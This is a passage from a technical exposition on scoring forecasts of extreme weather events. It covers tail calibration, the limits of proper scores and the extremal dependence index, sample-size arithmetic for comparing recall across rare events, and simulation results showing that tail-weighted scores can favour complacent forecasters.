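Some other properties cannot be elicited alone but can be computed from quantities that can. For example, an evaluator can elicit the mean and the mean square and compute the variance from them. But Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of well-behaved elicitable quantities is enough to compute a max-functional that has no largest value.

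#### Reporting the whole distribution

A proper score for full distributions doesn't solve the problem. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail, and let F_λ = λF + (1 − λ)G be the forecast. If S̄(A, B) is the expected penalty for issuing A when outcomes follow B, then Brehmer and Strokorb's bound is

S̄(F_λ, G) − S̄(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S̄(G, F) − S̄(F, F)].

The right side goes to zero as λ does, but the forecast has the wrong tail for every λ above zero. A forecast with the wrong tail can therefore score arbitrarily close to the best possible. This holds for all proper scores with finite expected values, including the tail-weighted ones, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* proves that using several scores together doesn't help.

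To see the size of the effect, suppose that outcomes exceed a level x with probability e^(−x), and that the forecast mixes in one part in a thousand of a distribution that exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)². For the CRPS, the expected loss from this error is exactly λ² ∫ (F − G)² dz, or 0.000000026, compared with a best possible score of 0.5. An evaluator would need more than 100 million independent cases before the expected difference reached two standard errors. The forecast probabilities compare with the true ones as follows:

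| True probability of exceeding the level | Forecast probability, relative to the truth |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1.015 times |
| One in a million | 5.6 times |
| One in a billion | about 2,100 times |

The table also shows when the theorem matters. Someone who needs the one-in-a-thousand level can ignore this error and score a forecast of that quantile directly, but no score computed from a few thousand cases is reliable for the one-in-a-million level. Brehmer and Strokorb also concede that, in practice, people often use max-functionals only as a step towards a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, both of which are easier to elicit.

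The limit of the extremal dependence indices has the same weakness. Suppose the share of cases that are hits falls as ω^(1/η), where ω is the event rate. Statisticians call η the coefficient of tail dependence, and Brehmer and Strokorb list it among the max-functionals. In the Gaussian example, η is (1 + ρ)/2 and the EDI approaches 2η − 1. If the forecast were perfect on a random 0.1% of days and Gaussian otherwise, η would be 1 and the EDI would approach a perfect score, although recall would approach only 0.1%. The EDI is still informative at observable event rates, but its limit is a poor guide to the quality of warnings.

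### Checking the tail directly

One response to these theorems is to check whether each forecast's tail is consistent with the outcomes, instead of ranking the forecasts by a single score. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* defines two conditions, which should hold more closely as the threshold t rises.

The condition for occurrence is that the occurrence ratio approaches 1, so that the forecasts give exceedances the right probability on average. The condition for severity concerns only outcomes above t. For each one, compute

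Z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the share of the forecast's own probability above t that lies between t and the outcome. If the forecasts have the right tail shape, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near 1, the outcomes keep landing at the far end of what the forecasts allowed, so the forecast tails are too thin.

A forecast can meet either condition and fail the other. A forecast that doubles the true probability of exceeding t and every higher threshold gets severity right but occurrence wrong. The paper gives an example of the opposite case. The outcome follows an exponential distribution whose scale changes from day to day, and the forecaster issues an exponential distribution with an unrelated scale drawn in the same way. The average exceedance probabilities are exactly right, but large outcomes mostly come on days when the true scale is large, which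 the forecaster can't identify, so the forecast fails the severity check badly.

The paper tests this on one-day-ahead rain forecasts from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble for 112 stations in central Europe, a total of 81,548 cases. It compares two versions of the same statistical correction, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which allows a heavier tail. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, but its tails were clearly too thin, while the GEV version passed most of the checks. Choosing by average score alone would therefore have favoured the logistic version despite its worse tail.

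The statistical tests support this conclusion, with some reservations. At 10 and 15 mm, the raw ensemble, a smoothed version of it and the logistic correction all had p-values of essentially zero for both severity and occurrence. The GEV correction had p-values of 0.01 at 10 mm and 0.83 at 15 mm for severity, and 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence. At 5 mm it failed the severity test. All these tests treat the cases as independent, but one storm can affect many stations, so the p-values are probably too small. The other three methods would probably still fail if the tests accounted for this dependence, but the GEV results are hard to interpret. Its better severity result at 15 mm may partly reflect the smaller number of cases, since only about 0.5% of outcomes were that high.

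A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution every day is perfectly tail calibrated but gives no warning of extreme events. Density comparisons have the same limitation. The paper proposes sorting the cases by information available beforehand, such as the weather pattern, and checking each group separately, a test that the long-run forecast fails. If only one of two forecasts stays calibrated under this finer sorting, we can prefer it, but the test doesn't rank them when both fail or when each passes for a different kind of sorting. Tail calibration is also defined by a limit that no data set reaches, so a forecast that passes at the 99.5th percentile may still be wrong beyond it.

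#### Using the spread of the scores

Taillardat and colleagues keep the CRPS but look at its whole distribution instead of its average. They show that a forecast that understates extremes and one that exaggerates them can have nearly the same average CRPS. In one of their heavy-tailed examples, the true forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.58. Halving both the scale and the shape parameter of the tail, which understates extremes, raises it to 0.68, and multiplying both by 1.6, which exaggerates them, raises it to 0.67.

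Their alternative uses the fact that, when the outcome is very high, the CRPS is close to the outcome minus a number that depends only on the forecast. If the forecast is the same long-run distribution every day, that number never changes, so the scores on extreme cases have nearly the same tail as the outcomes. An informative forecast changes from day to day, so its scores have a different distribution. Taillardat and colleagues measure the gap between the two distributions and turn it into an index that is 0 for the long-run forecast and higher for more informative ones.

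On French rainfall, forecasting methods that included an explicit model of the tail scored higher on the index. But the index uses only cases with extreme outcomes, so the forecaster's dilemma applies again. In a simulation with a million cases, a forecaster who exaggerated every expected value by half got the highest index. Taillardat and colleagues therefore discard uncalibrated forecasts before comparing the rest, so the index depends on a calibration check that is weakest in the far tail.

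### What 28 events can show

Even a well-chosen measure needs events. Take the 28 cases of heat far beyond the old record in the 2022 data that Van Velthoven and colleagues used, and suppose that a model caught 14 of them. If the events were independent, the standard error of its recall r would be

√(r(1 − r)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/28) = 0.094,

and the 95% confidence interval would run from 31% to 69%.

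Now suppose that a second model caught 18 of the same 28 events, a recall of 64%. The comparison depends only on the events that one model caught and the other missed. If the second model caught six that the first missed, and the first caught two that the second missed, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

In practice, cases from the same heatwave are not independent. If each heatwave supplies m cases, and the results within a heatwave have a correlation of κ, the effective number of events is

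n / (1 + (m − 1)κ).

With four heatwaves of seven cases each and a correlation of 0.5 between cases in the same heatwave, the 28 events provide only as much information as seven independent ones. The interval for a recall of 50% then widens to roughly 13% to 87%. An evaluator can account for the correlation by resampling whole heatwaves instead of single cases, but four heatwaves are few to resample from.

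Distinguishing two decent models takes many more events. At an event rate of 1%, with each forecast's threshold set at its own quantile, forecasts with correlations of 0.80 and 0.75 have recalls of 38% and 32%. If each forecast were tested on a separate set of events, each set would need roughly 1,000 independent events for an 80% chance of a significant difference. One station with daily forecasts would take about 274 years to record that many. Testing both forecasts on the same events requires fewer. Pooling stations supplies more events, but they aren't all independent because the same storm can affect several stations.

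### Whether weighting the tail helps to detect a bad model

Tail-weighted scores use every case. Lerch and colleagues used the Diebold–Mariano test to examine whether this solves the shortage of events. The test divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its estimated standard error, and rejects equal performance when the ratio is large.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the ordinary logarithmic score to do well. Suppose that one of two fully specified densities, f₀ and f₁, generated the data. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that, among all tests with the same rate of false rejections of f₀, the one most likely to detect f₁ rejects f₀ when

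Σ log f₁(yₜ) − Σ log f₀(yₜ) > log k

for a suitable constant k. The left side is the difference between the two forecasts' total logarithmic scores over all cases, with no extra weight on the tail. A weighted score discards some of this information, so a test based on it can't have more power at the same rate of false rejections.

In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the truth was a standard normal distribution and the competitor was a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. They increased the sample size as the threshold became more extreme, so that about five outcomes always lay beyond it. This takes 500 cases at the 1% level and 5,000 at the 0.1% level. They tested both weighted and unweighted scores, and the ordinary logarithmic score had much higher power than the weighted ones in one-sided tests at the most extreme thresholds. The larger samples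 explain why an earlier study with the same design had seemed to show that weighted scores gain power further into the tail.

The competitor's density explains this, because it has heavier tails than the normal distribution but is also 23% higher at the centre, where thousands of ordinary cases reveal the mistake. Those cases are useful for testing whether the model is wrong anywhere. They are less relevant to whether the tail is wrong, because a model can be accurate in the centre and poor in the tail, or the reverse. The lemma also assumes that one of the two candidates is exactly true, which is never the case for real weather forecasts.

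Lerch and colleagues therefore tried a design meant to favour weighted scores. The two forecasts were identical below zero and differed only above it, neither matched the true distribution, and each test used 100 cases. One forecast was an equal mixture of the true distribution and the other forecast, so it was the better of the two. When the true distribution had a normal tail and the other forecast a heavy one, tests using the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score favoured the mixture more often as the threshold rose. When the tails were swapped, raising the threshold made these tests favour the mixture less often and the other forecast more often.

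With few or no outcomes above the threshold, these scores depend almost entirely on how much probability each forecast puts there, and the forecast that puts less there scores better. The success in the normal case may have had the same cause, since the mixture had the lighter tail of the two forecasts.

A small example shows how often this can mislead. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.5%. An honest forecaster reports 0.5% for every case, a complacent one reports 0.1%, and their forecasts are otherwise identical. Under the censored likelihood score, the complacent forecaster wins a test of 100 cases whenever no event occurs, which happens 61% of the time. In a test of 1,000 cases, the complacent forecaster wins if two or fewer events occur, which happens 12% of the time. The score is proper, but that only guarantees that honest forecasts score best on average over many such tests.
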